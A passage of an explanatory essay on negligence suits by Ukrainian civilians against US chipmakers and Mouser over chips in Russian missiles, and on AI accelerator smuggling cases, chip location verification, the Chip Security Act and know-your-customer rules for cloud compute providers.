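PLCAA does not cover computer chips, so someone injured by a weapon with an American chip in it can sue the chipmaker for ordinary negligence. On December 10, 2025, Ukrainian civilians filed five such suits in a Dallas state court against Texas Instruments, AMD, Intel and the distributor Mouser Electronics over Russian missile and drone attacks.

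The plaintiffs allege negligent distribution. *Lawsuits* (Curriden, 2025), an article in The Texas Lawbook, quotes the 106-page complaint, in which the plaintiffs blame "failures in the export-controls, sanctions-compliance and distributor-screening".

### Five attacks

Euromaidan Press' *Merchants of death* (2025) describes the attacks behind the suits.

| Date | Place | Weapon | What it hit | Some of the victims |
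|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Rzhyshchiv | Shahed drones | School dormitory | Roman, 17, killed |
| April 2023 | Uman | Kh-101 cruise missile | Apartment building | Galyna Bereziyuk, 61, killed |
| June 2023 | Kryvyi Rih | Kh-101 cruise missile | Warehouse distributing water | Anton Babich, 21, and Andrii, 17, killed |
| July 2024 | Kyiv | Kh-101 cruise missile | Okhmatdyt Children's Hospital | Viktoriia Didovets, a nurse, badly injured |
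| April 2025 | Kryvyi Rih | Iskander-M ballistic missile | Playground | Tymofii, 3, and Alina Kutcenko, 15, killed |

Accounts differ on some of the numbers. Euromaidan Press reports six deaths at Rzhyshchiv, while B4Ukraine's *Lawsuit filed on behalf of Ukrainians killed and injured* reports nine. B4Ukraine is a campaigning coalition, and some of its members helped bring the suits. Reform Austin's *U.S. Technology in Russian Missiles?* counts about 20 plaintiffs, representing 14 people killed and six injured.

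### What was in the wreckage

Before filing, the plaintiffs' lawyers spent nine days in Ukraine photographing the insides of drones and missiles. They found Texas Instruments logos, Intel parts and American identification numbers. Mikal Watts, one of the lawyers, said enough of a drone's electronics survives impact to show "names of companies from Dallas, Texas", according to HPPR's *Texas companies supplied technology used in Russian missile attacks on Ukraine* (2025).

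The plaintiffs also cite a 2023 study by the Kyiv School of Economics and a working group on sanctions. According to *US chip companies are being sued for allegedly powering Russian drones* (Desmarais, 2025), the study identified 174 foreign components in Russian military drones and attributed 36 of them to Texas Instruments and Xilinx, a brand owned by AMD.

These are ordinary chips, not AI accelerators. The most sophisticated are probably the field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), whose circuits can be configured after purchase. Telephone networks and medical scanners use FPGAs, and weapons can use them to process sensor signals. The makers sell many of their chips through distributors to a great many businesses. Smugglers divert AI accelerators too, but those cost far more and go to fewer buyers, so a maker has more reason to ask about each order.

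### The distributor and the missing checks

The plaintiffs say the chips reached the Russian military through middlemen, including Iranian and Chinese ones, and don't accuse anyone of selling to it directly. Vladyslav Vlasiuk, Ukraine's commissioner for sanctions policy, describes "a chain of three or four intermediaries" in YAC News' *U.S. chips made in 2026 found in Russian attack drone* (2026).

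Mouser, a distributor owned by Berkshire Hathaway, was closer to those middlemen than the chipmakers were. According to one suit, it helped several makers' chips, including those of Texas Instruments and Intel, reach shell companies that Russian proxies ran. If that is true, Mouser dealt directly with the suspicious buyers, as Badger Guns did, and could have asked who they were. The chipmakers are more like a gun maker whose distributor supplies a crooked shop.

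The complaints against all four companies are similar. Government agencies, journalists and investigators had warned that Russia was obtaining the companies' chips, but the companies allegedly failed to take reasonable precautions. The complaints allege that they did not properly assess high-risk customers and kept dealing with distributors whom public reports had linked to sanctioned buyers. Kohanets, in *Major US Chipmakers Face Dallas Lawsuit for Allegedly Powering Russian Missile Attacks*, mentions an earlier report that Russia had obtained chips through a Dallas chipmaker's online store. A company could reduce that risk fairly cheaply by holding large online orders from unfamiliar buyers until someone has checked what the buyers do.

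The claim about distributors is the most promising of these. It resembles one that New York's highest court left open in *Hamilton*: a claim against a gun maker that has reason to know a particular distributor is supplying traffickers. But the claim needs names and dates, because a company can learn little about which customer to drop from a warning that Russia is buying American chips somewhere.

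### The companies' answers

Intel said that it does no business in Russia, stopped shipments there promptly after the invasion, and holds its distributors to the same export rules it follows. Texas Instruments (2024) had already said that it stopped selling into Russia in February 2022 and that it strongly opposed the military use of its chips. AMD had earlier said that it complied with sanctions, and Mouser said it would answer in court.

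Texas Instruments' directors went further when some investors proposed that the company track where its chips end up, replying that complete traceability was "unachievable". Watts replied that if people can find their friends through their iPhones, chipmakers can find their chips. The comparison is poor, because a phone has a battery, a radio and an owner who has agreed to share a location, and a small chip soldered to a circuit board has none of these. But the directors were answering a demand for *complete* traceability, which negligence law doesn't require. A company can take reasonable care in selling to its first buyer without tracking every chip after that.

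Senator Richard Blumenthal had made much the same accusation as the plaintiffs at a hearing in September 2024, after a year-long Senate investigation. He told representatives of the three chipmakers that "knowing neglect or willful ignorance" by American companies enabled the flow of chips to Russia. The companies therefore had a warning by then, but it came after four of the five attacks.

### From state to federal court

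The companies moved the suits to federal court within hours, and Judge Sidney Fitzwater in Dallas took them as a single case, *Dmytrivina v. Texas Instruments*. The plaintiffs at first asked him to send it back to state court, but they changed their minds at a hearing on February 18, 2026.

Watts said his team had learned that the federal government had told Texas Instruments, Intel and AMD that their practices broke export-control law, but he declined to discuss the evidence (Curriden, 2026, *TI, Intel, AMD and Mouser Successfully Move Ukrainian Lawsuits to Federal Court*). Such a notice would be strong evidence that the companies knew about a problem and were careless in not fixing it. But unless it identified particular shipments, it would not connect the problem to the missile that hit Uman.

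The companies then asked Fitzwater to dismiss the case, and some of their arguments closely follow the gun makers'. They said the plaintiffs wanted to make them liable "for failing to protect others from third-party criminal acts", which is the no-duty argument that succeeded in *Hamilton*. They also pointed out that the export-control laws give private people no right to sue over a violation. The plaintiffs therefore had to find their right to sue in Texas law. They could still claim negligence, because a state court can sometimes use a breach of federal law as evidence of carelessness.

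The plaintiffs' negligent entrustment theory looks especially weak in Texas. Watts wrote that the companies had a duty not to "entrust their dangerous instrumentalities to a known violent actor". But the Texas Supreme Court had held in the Sutherland Springs case that a sale cannot be negligent entrustment, and the chipmakers had not even sold to the violent actor.

The companies' argument about time limits mainly affected the suits over the 2023 attacks. Texas allows two years for such claims, and the plaintiffs sued more than two years after the attacks of March, April and June 2023 but within two years of those of July 2024 and April 2025. *TI, Tech Firms Want Ukrainian Lawsuit Dismissed* (Curriden, 2026) quotes the plaintiffs' reply that they had been misled by the companies and could not have learned of the wrongdoing before September 2024. Their lawyers also argued that war suspends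 the deadline.

### "How do we know what ordinary care is?"

Fitzwater asked Robert Julian, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, this question at the hearing on May 19. Julian answered, "Expert testimony and common sense." He added that the chips were dangerous commodities and that nobody would be in court if they were not.

The second part of that answer is circular, because almost any useful component is dangerous inside a missile. Julian made a stronger argument when he said that federal export rules call for sellers to know their customers and look for red flags, such as a buyer that will not say how it plans to use the goods. The Hamilton plaintiffs had given a fuller answer. Their witnesses named specific precautions, and the plaintiffs could point to a gun maker that already used one of them.

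*Tech Companies Make Their Case for Dismissing Ukrainian Tort Lawsuits* (Curriden, 2026) also reports that Texas Instruments' lawyer, Tom Melsheimer, thought the plaintiffs had to go beyond the presence of chips and show facts suggesting that the chips in these particular missiles came from these manufacturers and "got there through misconduct".

### Why export law did not block the suits

On July 1, 2026, Fitzwater held that federal law did not preempt the claims, but he dismissed them because the plaintiffs had not adequately alleged causation.

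The companies had to argue that the suits conflicted with federal policy. Export controls are a tool of foreign policy. The president's officials decide which violations to punish and how severely, and they may be lenient with a company for diplomatic reasons or because it cooperated. The companies argued that letting Texas juries award damages for the same violations would undermine the president's ability to speak for the country "with one voice".

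Courts sometimes accept this kind of argument. In 2000 the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that penalized companies doing business with Burma, partly because it weakened the president's control over federal sanctions. But Massachusetts had in effect adopted its own foreign policy, while the Ukrainians were asking companies to take care not to sell where federal law already forbade it. Julian told Fitzwater that the case did not affect foreign policy "at all". He then weakened that claim somewhat by relying on President Clinton's 1994 agreement with Ukraine and Russia over nuclear weapons.

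The plaintiffs had a better argument from the text of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, one of the main statutes behind export controls. They read the act as leaving other administrative and judicial remedies for violations of its rules unrestricted. A negligence suit is a judicial remedy, so Congress apparently expected some private claims alongside the government's penalties. That wording gives Fitzwater's conclusion good support.

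The act's wording may not support every negligence claim equally well, because it concerns remedies for *violations*. It would be less help to a plaintiff who argued that a chipmaker had followed every export rule but should still have investigated its distributors' customers. The company could reply that federal officials had already decided how much checking to require. A trial judge's ruling also does not bind other courts. Still, the same act governs exports of AI accelerators, so a compute seller that raised the preemption defense would have to explain why Fitzwater was wrong.

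### What was missing on causation

Texas law required the plaintiffs to allege facts showing that the companies' conduct was a cause in fact of their injuries. Under the test in the ruling, a defendant's act or omission must have been "a substantial factor in bringing about the injuries", without which the harm would not have occurred (quoted in Curriden, 2026, *Judge*).

In the case of the Uman missile and Texas Instruments, for example, the plaintiffs needed facts suggesting that

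1. this missile contained a Texas Instruments chip;
2. the chip reached Russia through a sale that a careful company would have prevented; and
3. without that sale, the missile would not have hit the building.

The companies said the plaintiffs had failed even at the first step, because they had not shown which chips were in which weapons. The plaintiffs alleged that the defendants' parts were found in the remains of the weapons. Melsheimer argued that the many chips from other manufacturers undermined this, but a missile can contain parts from twenty companies and need all of them to fly. In *Hamilton*, by contrast, a single maker's gun had fired the bullet, so evidence against one maker helped to clear the others.

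The second step is much harder, because the logo on a chip identifies its maker but not its buyers. The companies noted that Russia could legally obtain such components before the strict export rules of 2022. A factory could have built the missiles of early 2023 with chips it had bought lawfully and stored. This explanation becomes less likely with each later attack, though an old chip could still turn up in a weapon used in 2025.

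The third step concerns substitutes. Let q be the probability that the chip came through a sale the company should have prevented, and let s be the probability that Russia could not then have replaced the chip in time. The probability that the company's carelessness was necessary for the attack is

q × s

If q were 0.7 and s were 0.6, both invented figures, their product would be 0.42. That is below 0.5, so the plaintiffs would lose at trial even though each step on its own was more likely than not.

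The evidence about s is mixed. Victoria Vyshnivska, a researcher at a Ukrainian anti-corruption group, says that Russia has no domestic chips of comparable quality and that a missile without such chips is "just explosives in a casing". But Russia can use substitutes made elsewhere. According to YAC News, Chinese parts made up 65% of the foreign electronics in one older type of drone by May 2026, while American parts still made up more than 70% in two newer jet-powered types. So s probably depends on the weapon. If one distributor turns a buyer away, the buyer may also get the same American chip from another, much as other Milwaukee shops replaced part of Badger's sales.

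Fitzwater was judging a complaint, before either side had to produce evidence. He did not find that the weapons lacked the companies' chips or that the companies had been careful.

### Tracing a chip to a sale

Chips have no counterpart to the federal system for tracing guns. A cheap chip usually carries a part number and a date or batch code, both of which it shares with many other chips. Some more expensive chips have unique identifiers, but these help only if someone recorded which customer received each chip.

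A plaintiff might still connect a batch code with a sale. The manufacturer's records may show which distributor received the batch, and the distributor's invoices may show who bought from it. Customs records may show one of those buyers shipping the same part to Russia. This evidence is weak if the batch went to two hundred customers, but if it went to only five, and one was a trading company that the government had already named as a Russian supplier, the plaintiff has a plausible account of how the chip got to Russia.

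Evidence identifying a particular reseller would be the most useful, because it bears on both carelessness and causation. Selling to that trading company after the warning would be a specific act that a careful distributor would have avoided. Mexico's case against the gun makers failed partly because Mexico did not name the crooked dealers.

Date codes can at least show that Russia bought a part after the 2022 restrictions began. On August 12, 2026, Ukrainian forces shot down a drone near Kyiv. Ukraine's military intelligence agency later listed the date codes on twelve of its parts, and all were from 2024 or later, including seven from 2026. Some timing chips with the markings of CTS, an Illinois company, dated from March 2026. Vlasiuk said the drone also contained parts by Texas Instruments. However, this drone was not involved in any of the five attacks, and a recent date does not identify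 the seller.

Much of the other evidence is in the companies' own files, but plaintiffs can use other sources before they get access to those files. Ukrainian prosecutors have catalogued more than 16,000 foreign components from Russian weapons and have sent other governments 28 requests for legal assistance. The federal warnings that Watts described could also help if they listed particular shipments.

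No amended complaint or appeal has been publicly reported in the Dallas case. On August 11, 2026, the law firm DiCello Levitt (2026) announced a suit in New York against Ubiquiti, which makes networking equipment. Seven Ukrainians are seeking more than $75 million, according to Pinsent Masons' *Ukrainians sue US manufacturer over use of tech by Russian drone ‘hunters’*. They say Russian drone operators used Ubiquiti's radio bridges, which link distant points wirelessly, in attacks on civilians. A radio bridge is a finished device, usually with its own serial number, so these plaintiffs may find it easier to trace one to a buyer, but they will still have to connect it with a particular attack.

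### How much the government has fined exporters

Watts said he wanted to make careless selling "so expensive" that the companies would wish they had changed their practices. The government's penalties have been small. Between January 2025 and November 2026, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau imposed six corporate penalties over exports to Russia, according to a law firm's tabulation reported by YAC News. They totaled $5.6 million, an average of less than $1 million each, and two of the six also involved China. The total covers exports generally, so the penalties for chips alone may be lower.

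In the same period the bureau fined Applied Materials $252 million and Cadence Design Systems $95 million over exports to China, together about 62 times the total for Russia. The bureau can evidently impose large penalties when it chooses to. In February 2025 the Justice Department disbanded the task force that had prosecuted violations of the Russia sanctions.

Individuals can go to prison for illegal exports. The Justice Department (2026) reported that a judge in Texas sentenced a Bulgarian man to time served after 38 months in custody for an illegal export scheme. But a $1 million fine is trivial for a large chipmaker, and the Ukrainians were seeking hundreds of millions. Fines this small give a company little reason to pay for better checks, which strengthens the case for private suits. More enforcement would also help the plaintiffs in those suits, because an official penalty order often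 names the goods, the buyer and the dates of the sales.

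## What accelerator makers and cloud providers can know about their buyers

A single AI accelerator can cost as much as a new car, and running a few thousand of them requires a building with an industrial power supply. Accelerator sellers can therefore find out more about their buyers than the makers of the ordinary chips in Russian missiles could about theirs. Since October 2022, exporters have needed a license to send the most capable accelerators to China, and American prosecutors have described in some detail how smugglers got them there.

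### An order for 2,400 accelerators

In October 2025 Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to the Department of Justice, which calls its investigation Operation Gatekeeper, they had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of NVIDIA H100 and H200 accelerators between October 2024 and May 2025.

The Wire China traced one of the orders through court documents. On January 15, 2025, a company called Fortune Global wired $1.5 million to Hao Global. Two days later Hsu paid the same sum to the computer maker Lenovo as a deposit on a $55.6 million order. The order was for 300 baseboards, circuit boards that carry eight accelerators each, with 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s in all. Hsu and Lenovo agreed to split it into three transactions, starting with 32 boards.

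Hsu sent chips to China and Hong Kong through Singapore and Malaysia with false shipping papers, according to Covering Katy, a local news site. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth arrived. At about $23,000 a chip, the price in the Lenovo order, that would be about 2,200 accelerators. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2025) writes that the wider network used straw purchasers and American warehouses. FEDagent's *Law Enforcement Busts $160M AI Chip Smuggling Ring* reports that the smugglers relabeled chips with the name of a fake company, "SANDKYAN".

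| Company | Role | What it knew | What it could have checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Maker | Presumably only that Lenovo was buying boards | Which of Lenovo's customers were placing large new orders |
| Lenovo | Server company | The reseller's name, the size of the order and the deposit | Who would run the boards, and in which data center |
| Hao Global | Reseller | That it was sending chips to China | It was the smuggler, so it had nothing to find out |

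Lenovo is not among the defendants that prosecutors announced, and Hsu's side obtained chips by lying about where they were going. But that kind of lie is easier to check than a gun buyer's intentions, which a dealer cannot inspect. 2,400 of these accelerators draw about 1.7 megawatts before cooling, as much as well over a thousand American homes, so their real user must have a data center. Lenovo could have asked for the data center's address and for the contract between Hao Global and whoever owned it.

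Tracing the money would have been harder. The Wire China found regulatory filings that described Fortune Global as a subsidiary of another company, Shengda. Lenovo would have needed to know that Fortune Global existed to make the same search, but the deposit it received came from Hsu.

### The servers that went through Taiwan

The next case was more than ten times as large, and the alleged smugglers included people at the server company itself. In a sealed indictment dated March 17, 2026, and released on March 19, prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and director of the server maker Super Micro Computer, along with its general manager in Taiwan and a contractor (*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, 2026).

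The buyer on paper was a company in Southeast Asia that ordered about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers* describes how the servers allegedly reached China. Liaw and the Taiwan manager directed the buyer's executives to order from Super Micro, which shipped the servers, many of them assembled in the United States, to its own facilities in Taiwan and then delivered them to the buyer. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Servers worth $510 million allegedly went this way in about three weeks of April and May 2025.

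A broker has pleaded guilty and Liaw denies the charges, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. Super Micro is not a defendant (CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation*).

If the charges are true, better questions from Super Micro's sales staff would have achieved little, because a director was helping the buyer answer them. Inspections might not have helped either. Prosecutors say the group set out dummy servers for inspectors to count and used a hair dryer to loosen labels from the real ones.

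NVIDIA was further from the buyer, but it had some reason to be cautious about Super Micro, which had broken export rules before (Gerut, 2026). The Stack adds that Hindenburg Research accused Super Micro in 2024 of extensive sanctions evasion, which Super Micro denied. Hindenburg was a short-seller and profited when a company's share price fell, so its accusation alone would not have justified cutting Super Micro off, though it might have justified asking where the Southeast Asian customer was running the servers it bought. Servers worth $2.5 billion would need roughly 100 megawatts, and a data center of that size is hard to fake.

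### What NVIDIA knew about Megaspeed

NVIDIA's own knowledge is clearer in the case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Megaspeed reportedly acquired $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion worth of NVIDIA hardware from 2023 on, including more than 136,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the most common kind of accelerator (EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026)).

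The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, according to a joint statement from the Department of Justice (2026) and Commerce. In May 2025 its investigators asked NVIDIA for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June NVIDIA put the company on its "no sell" list. But NVIDIA's general counsel, Tim Teter, has told lawmakers that officials had sought records about Megaspeed in late 2024 (EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026)). If the 2024 request went to NVIDIA, the company had a reason to look into Megaspeed about half a year before putting it on the list.

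NVIDIA's defense is that nobody formally warned it. The Commerce Department can use an "is informed" letter to notify a company that it needs a license to ship to a particular customer. An NVIDIA spokesperson quoted in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) said there had been no such letter about Megaspeed and that the block was voluntary. This is a fair answer to a charge of defying the government but a weaker one to a charge of carelessness, because a request for all of one customer's sales records is a strong hint that something may be wrong with that customer.

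Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, spent eleven hours with two House committees on December 1, 2026. On arriving, he said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. Representative Gregory Meeks said afterwards that Huang had agreed under oath that some NVIDIA chips had reached China, though these were not necessarily Megaspeed's. According to the Republican majority's summary, Huang did not know or could not recall what checks NVIDIA had made on Megaspeed. CBS News' *Jensen Huang's testimony showed "willful blindness" over national security risks* (2026) reported that the chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee had accused him of "willful blindness".

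A chief executive may well not know what is in one customer's file, though this customer was unusually large, having spent nearly $5 billion. Huang has also faced questions about an undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive who is not related to him. He said he did not believe he had given her confidential information.

Prosecutors have announced no charges against Megaspeed. They have subpoenaed NVIDIA, but NVIDIA is not the target, according to a source quoted in *DOJ serves Nvidia subpoenas related to alleged Chinese spy's data center company* (McGreevy, Gibson and Spunt, 2026). The checks NVIDIA made before June 2025 are therefore still mostly unknown, but NVIDIA was clearly able to stop supplying a very large customer within about a month of the May request.

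### How many accelerators reach China

Nobody counts smuggled chips, so estimates depend heavily on assumptions. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, written for the Center for a New American Security, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is so wide because they worked from public reporting and had to use judgment about unreported deals.

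The prosecutions offer a rough check on the 2024 estimate. Megaspeed paid about $35,000 for each GPU, including the rest of the hardware. At that price, the $510 million worth of servers in the Super Micro case would contain nearly 15,000 accelerators. If one alleged scheme moved that many in three weeks, the low end of the 2024 estimate looks too low for 2025. If the full $2.5 billion worth went on to China, that would be about 70,000 accelerators.

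By November 2026 the Trump administration had charged seventeen people in six investigations of semiconductor smuggling. In October officers arrested the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles over more than $300 million worth of servers (Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026)). The number of arrests and charges depends partly on how hard the authorities look, so more arrests do not necessarily mean more smuggling.

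### The warning signs that Commerce published

On May 13, 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, published guidance for companies that sell advanced chips. It listed warning signs of diversion and recommended checks to make before a sale. The warning signs include a customer that began buying such chips only after the October 2022 controls, that has owners in China, or that will not name the final user. The checks include asking whether the data center has the power and cooling to run the chips ordered.

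Hsu placed his order with Lenovo four months before this guidance appeared. But the export regulations already included the general advice about red flags, which the Ukrainians' lawyers cited in Dallas. The new guidance applied that advice to accelerators.

Many export offenses depend on what the seller knew, so the guidance matters even though it does not itself forbid any sale. The regulations define knowledge broadly, to include awareness of a high probability that something is so, and officials can infer knowledge from a company's conscious disregard of facts or willful avoidance of them. A seller that has read the guidance's warning signs, noticed several of them and shipped anyway will find it hard to claim ignorance.

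How much does one warning sign tell a seller? Suppose, with invented figures, that 2% of buyers intend to divert chips, and that a sign appears in 80% of those buyers and 10% of honest ones. The chance that a buyer with the sign intends diversion is

(0.02 × 0.8) / (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.1) ≈ 0.14

So six out of seven buyers with the sign would be honest. Many legitimate cloud companies also started buying accelerators after 2022, because demand for AI took off then. One sign is a good reason to ask for documents or visit a site, but not to refuse a sale. The case for refusal is stronger when a customer shows several unrelated signs or will not answer questions.

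### Checking where a chip is

A seller's checks usually end at delivery, which is when smugglers start changing labels. Location verification would let a seller check a chip afterwards. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be. If *c* is the speed of light, about 300 kilometers per millisecond, and *t* is the time for the round trip, the distance *d* satisfies

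d ≤ c × t / 2

If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,500 kilometers of the server, so it can't be in mainland China. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't speed it up. A slow reply proves little, because network congestion also causes delays, and a chip that never replies may be broken, disconnected or in China. The method also fails if someone can copy the key out of the chip.

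NVIDIA already has such a tool, Fleet Intelligence, which estimates location from data that servers report about themselves and from communication delays (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*). On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require non-American "neoclouds", newer companies that mainly rent out accelerators, to use it. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that NVIDIA will also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery, and that the tool monitors more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. Megaspeed alone acquired more GPUs than the tool covered at the time.

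The requirement is a considerable change for NVIDIA, which in August 2025 argued publicly against equipping its products with tracking devices or "kill switches" that would let someone disable a chip remotely. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called mandatory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster has said that NVIDIA staff privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) notes that the staff put nothing in writing and that NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment. Still, NVIDIA could hardly impose the tool on customers if it thought tracking was infeasible.

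Foster is a cosponsor of the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require a check of this kind. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment became public. The committee's text would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require that exported chips have a security mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has diverted them. The department could choose among several methods, including periodic on-site audits and location checks based on signal delay. An earlier version, the House Rules Committee's *DRAFT ANS FOR CHIP SECURITY ACT* (2025), also listed periodic certifications by American companies that control the chips.

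Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that inspectors need to arrive at random or with very little notice, because an owner who expects them can move things beforehand. The alleged dummy servers strengthen this objection, though inspectors on a surprise visit would also have to test that the machines work. Supporters such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund argue that reliable checks would let officials approve more exports, because they would no longer have to choose between blocking honest buyers and tolerating smugglers.

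The wording of the Chip Security Act has kept changing. A June 2026 amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) begins with an assessment of possible mechanisms and a report to Congress. On December 3, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach three chip bills to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The Chip Security Act had not yet become law.

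Even perfect location checks would not stop a Chinese company from getting around the controls by renting an accelerator in Malaysia over the internet, because the chip never moves. At a Senate hearing on December 3, Scott cited reports of Chinese developers using chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand this way (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The cloud provider is the company best placed to notice such rentals.

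### What a cloud provider sees

A cloud provider deals with its customer for as long as the customer uses its machines. It has the customer's account details, payment method and IP addresses, and it meters how many accelerators the customer uses and for how long to calculate the bill. Large providers usually limit how many accelerators a new account can rent. When a customer asks for a higher limit, the provider can ask what the extra machines are for.

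These records put a ceiling on how much computation the customer has done. If the customer uses *n* chips for *t* seconds, and each chip can perform at most *r* operations a second, the total *C* satisfies

C ≤ n × t × r

A provider can calculate an upper limit on how much computation a customer has done without looking at any of the customer's data. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ of the relevant operations a second, so ten thousand of them running for 100 days could perform at most about 8.6 × 10²⁵. In practice they would perform less than half of that.

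A cloud provider usually does not see what its customers' computation is for. Contracts and privacy law limit when providers can read customers' data, and customers often encrypt it. Some newer accelerators can keep data encrypted in memory even from the provider's administrators. Training a large model tends to look different from other work, because thousands of chips stay busy for weeks and constantly exchange data. But the provider cannot tell from this pattern whether the model will be used to design medicines or malware. A criminal who runs a finished model on eight rented chips looks like thousands of other small customers.

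A cloud provider can learn about a customer's activities without reading the customer's content, but it may need someone else to tell it what to look for, as Microsoft did in 2025. *The Guardian* had reported that an Israeli military unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Without accessing the recordings, Microsoft reviewed its own business records, including how much storage the customer used in the Netherlands, and said the records supported parts of the report. In September it disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services.

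Microsoft could also cut off a customer it was already serving. This would accomplish less if the customer had already finished training and downloaded the model, or could open another account under a different name. A provider that rents machines to a reseller has the same difficulty as a gun maker, since it knows the reseller but not the reseller's customers.

### Know-your-customer checks, from proposal to rule

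Banks have long had to verify who their clients are, mainly to prevent money laundering. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the U.S. government require companies that rent out AI compute to make similar checks. The checks would apply only above a threshold of computation, set high enough to exempt most customers and adjusted as technology changed. Providers would keep records and report high-risk customers. Egan and Heim thought this more precise than controls on chip sales, because a government could limit how much compute a customer used and have the provider suspend access at any time.

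Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues (2024) developed the idea in *Governing Through the Cloud*, arguing that providers could secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers were doing and enforce rules. They also thought providers could often use technical data they already had to tell what kind of work a customer was running. Both papers were about helping a regulator, and neither argued for letting injured people sue.

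In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American cloud providers, and foreign companies reselling their services, to verify the identity of foreign customers. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. Since a provider cannot know which customers are foreign until it asks, the rule would in practice have meant checking almost everyone. The department had not finished the rule when President Trump took office in January 2025 and revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement. The identity checks rested partly on a 2021 order that survived, but the proposal stalled.

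California's legislature passed its own version in August 2024 as part of SB 1047, a bill on the safety of large AI models. Anyone operating a large computing cluster would have needed written procedures for customers who rented enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, which meant roughly 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. The operator would have had to

- record the customer's identity, business purpose and means of payment;
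- assess whether the customer intended to train such a model;
- keep records of the internet addresses from which the customer connected; and
- be able to shut down promptly whatever the customer was running.

By the calculation above, 10,000 H100s running for 100 days would fall just short of the threshold even at full speed, so the clause would have affected very few customers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, mainly because it regulated models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them. He did not single out the customer checks in his objections, but the narrower AI safety law he signed a year later omitted them.

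A federal export control on remote access took effect on November 19, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a license for advanced chips used in data centers that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in, or with an ultimate parent in, China or other countries under an American arms embargo. It also requires a license to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

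The seller of a chip now has to know something about its buyer's customers. In Mexico's case, gun makers successfully argued that nobody had shown they paid attention to dealers "two levels down", but an accelerator seller that pays no attention to who is renting from a foreign data center risks breaking the export rules. *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reports that NVIDIA has warned its customers about the new rule. Earlier that month, NVIDIA reportedly told foreign cloud providers that at least 51% of their revenue had to come from outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). That threshold gives NVIDIA little information about the customers behind the other 49%.

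The exception for American buyers makes ownership important too, because a seller that checks only for an American address would miss Chinese-owned companies in the United States. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) relays a CBS investigation that found such companies leasing or selling accelerators on to Southeast Asia.

These checks burden honest buyers. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, which sells NVIDIA systems in Malaysia, told Martin that customers who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". He was still willing to adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped his customers get approval. The new rule is about China and does not require a provider to ask whether a customer in Ohio is planning a cyberattack. No federal rule in force requires cloud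 providers to run a general check on their customers.

### Serving a customer after a warning

A provider may learn that a customer is breaking the law and keep serving it anyway. The Supreme Court considered a similar situation on March 25, 2026, in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Cox sells internet connections to millions of homes and businesses. A monitoring firm working for record companies had sent it more than 163,000 notices linking subscribers' connections to illegal copying of music. Cox issued warnings and suspended some accounts, but it kept serving many repeat offenders.

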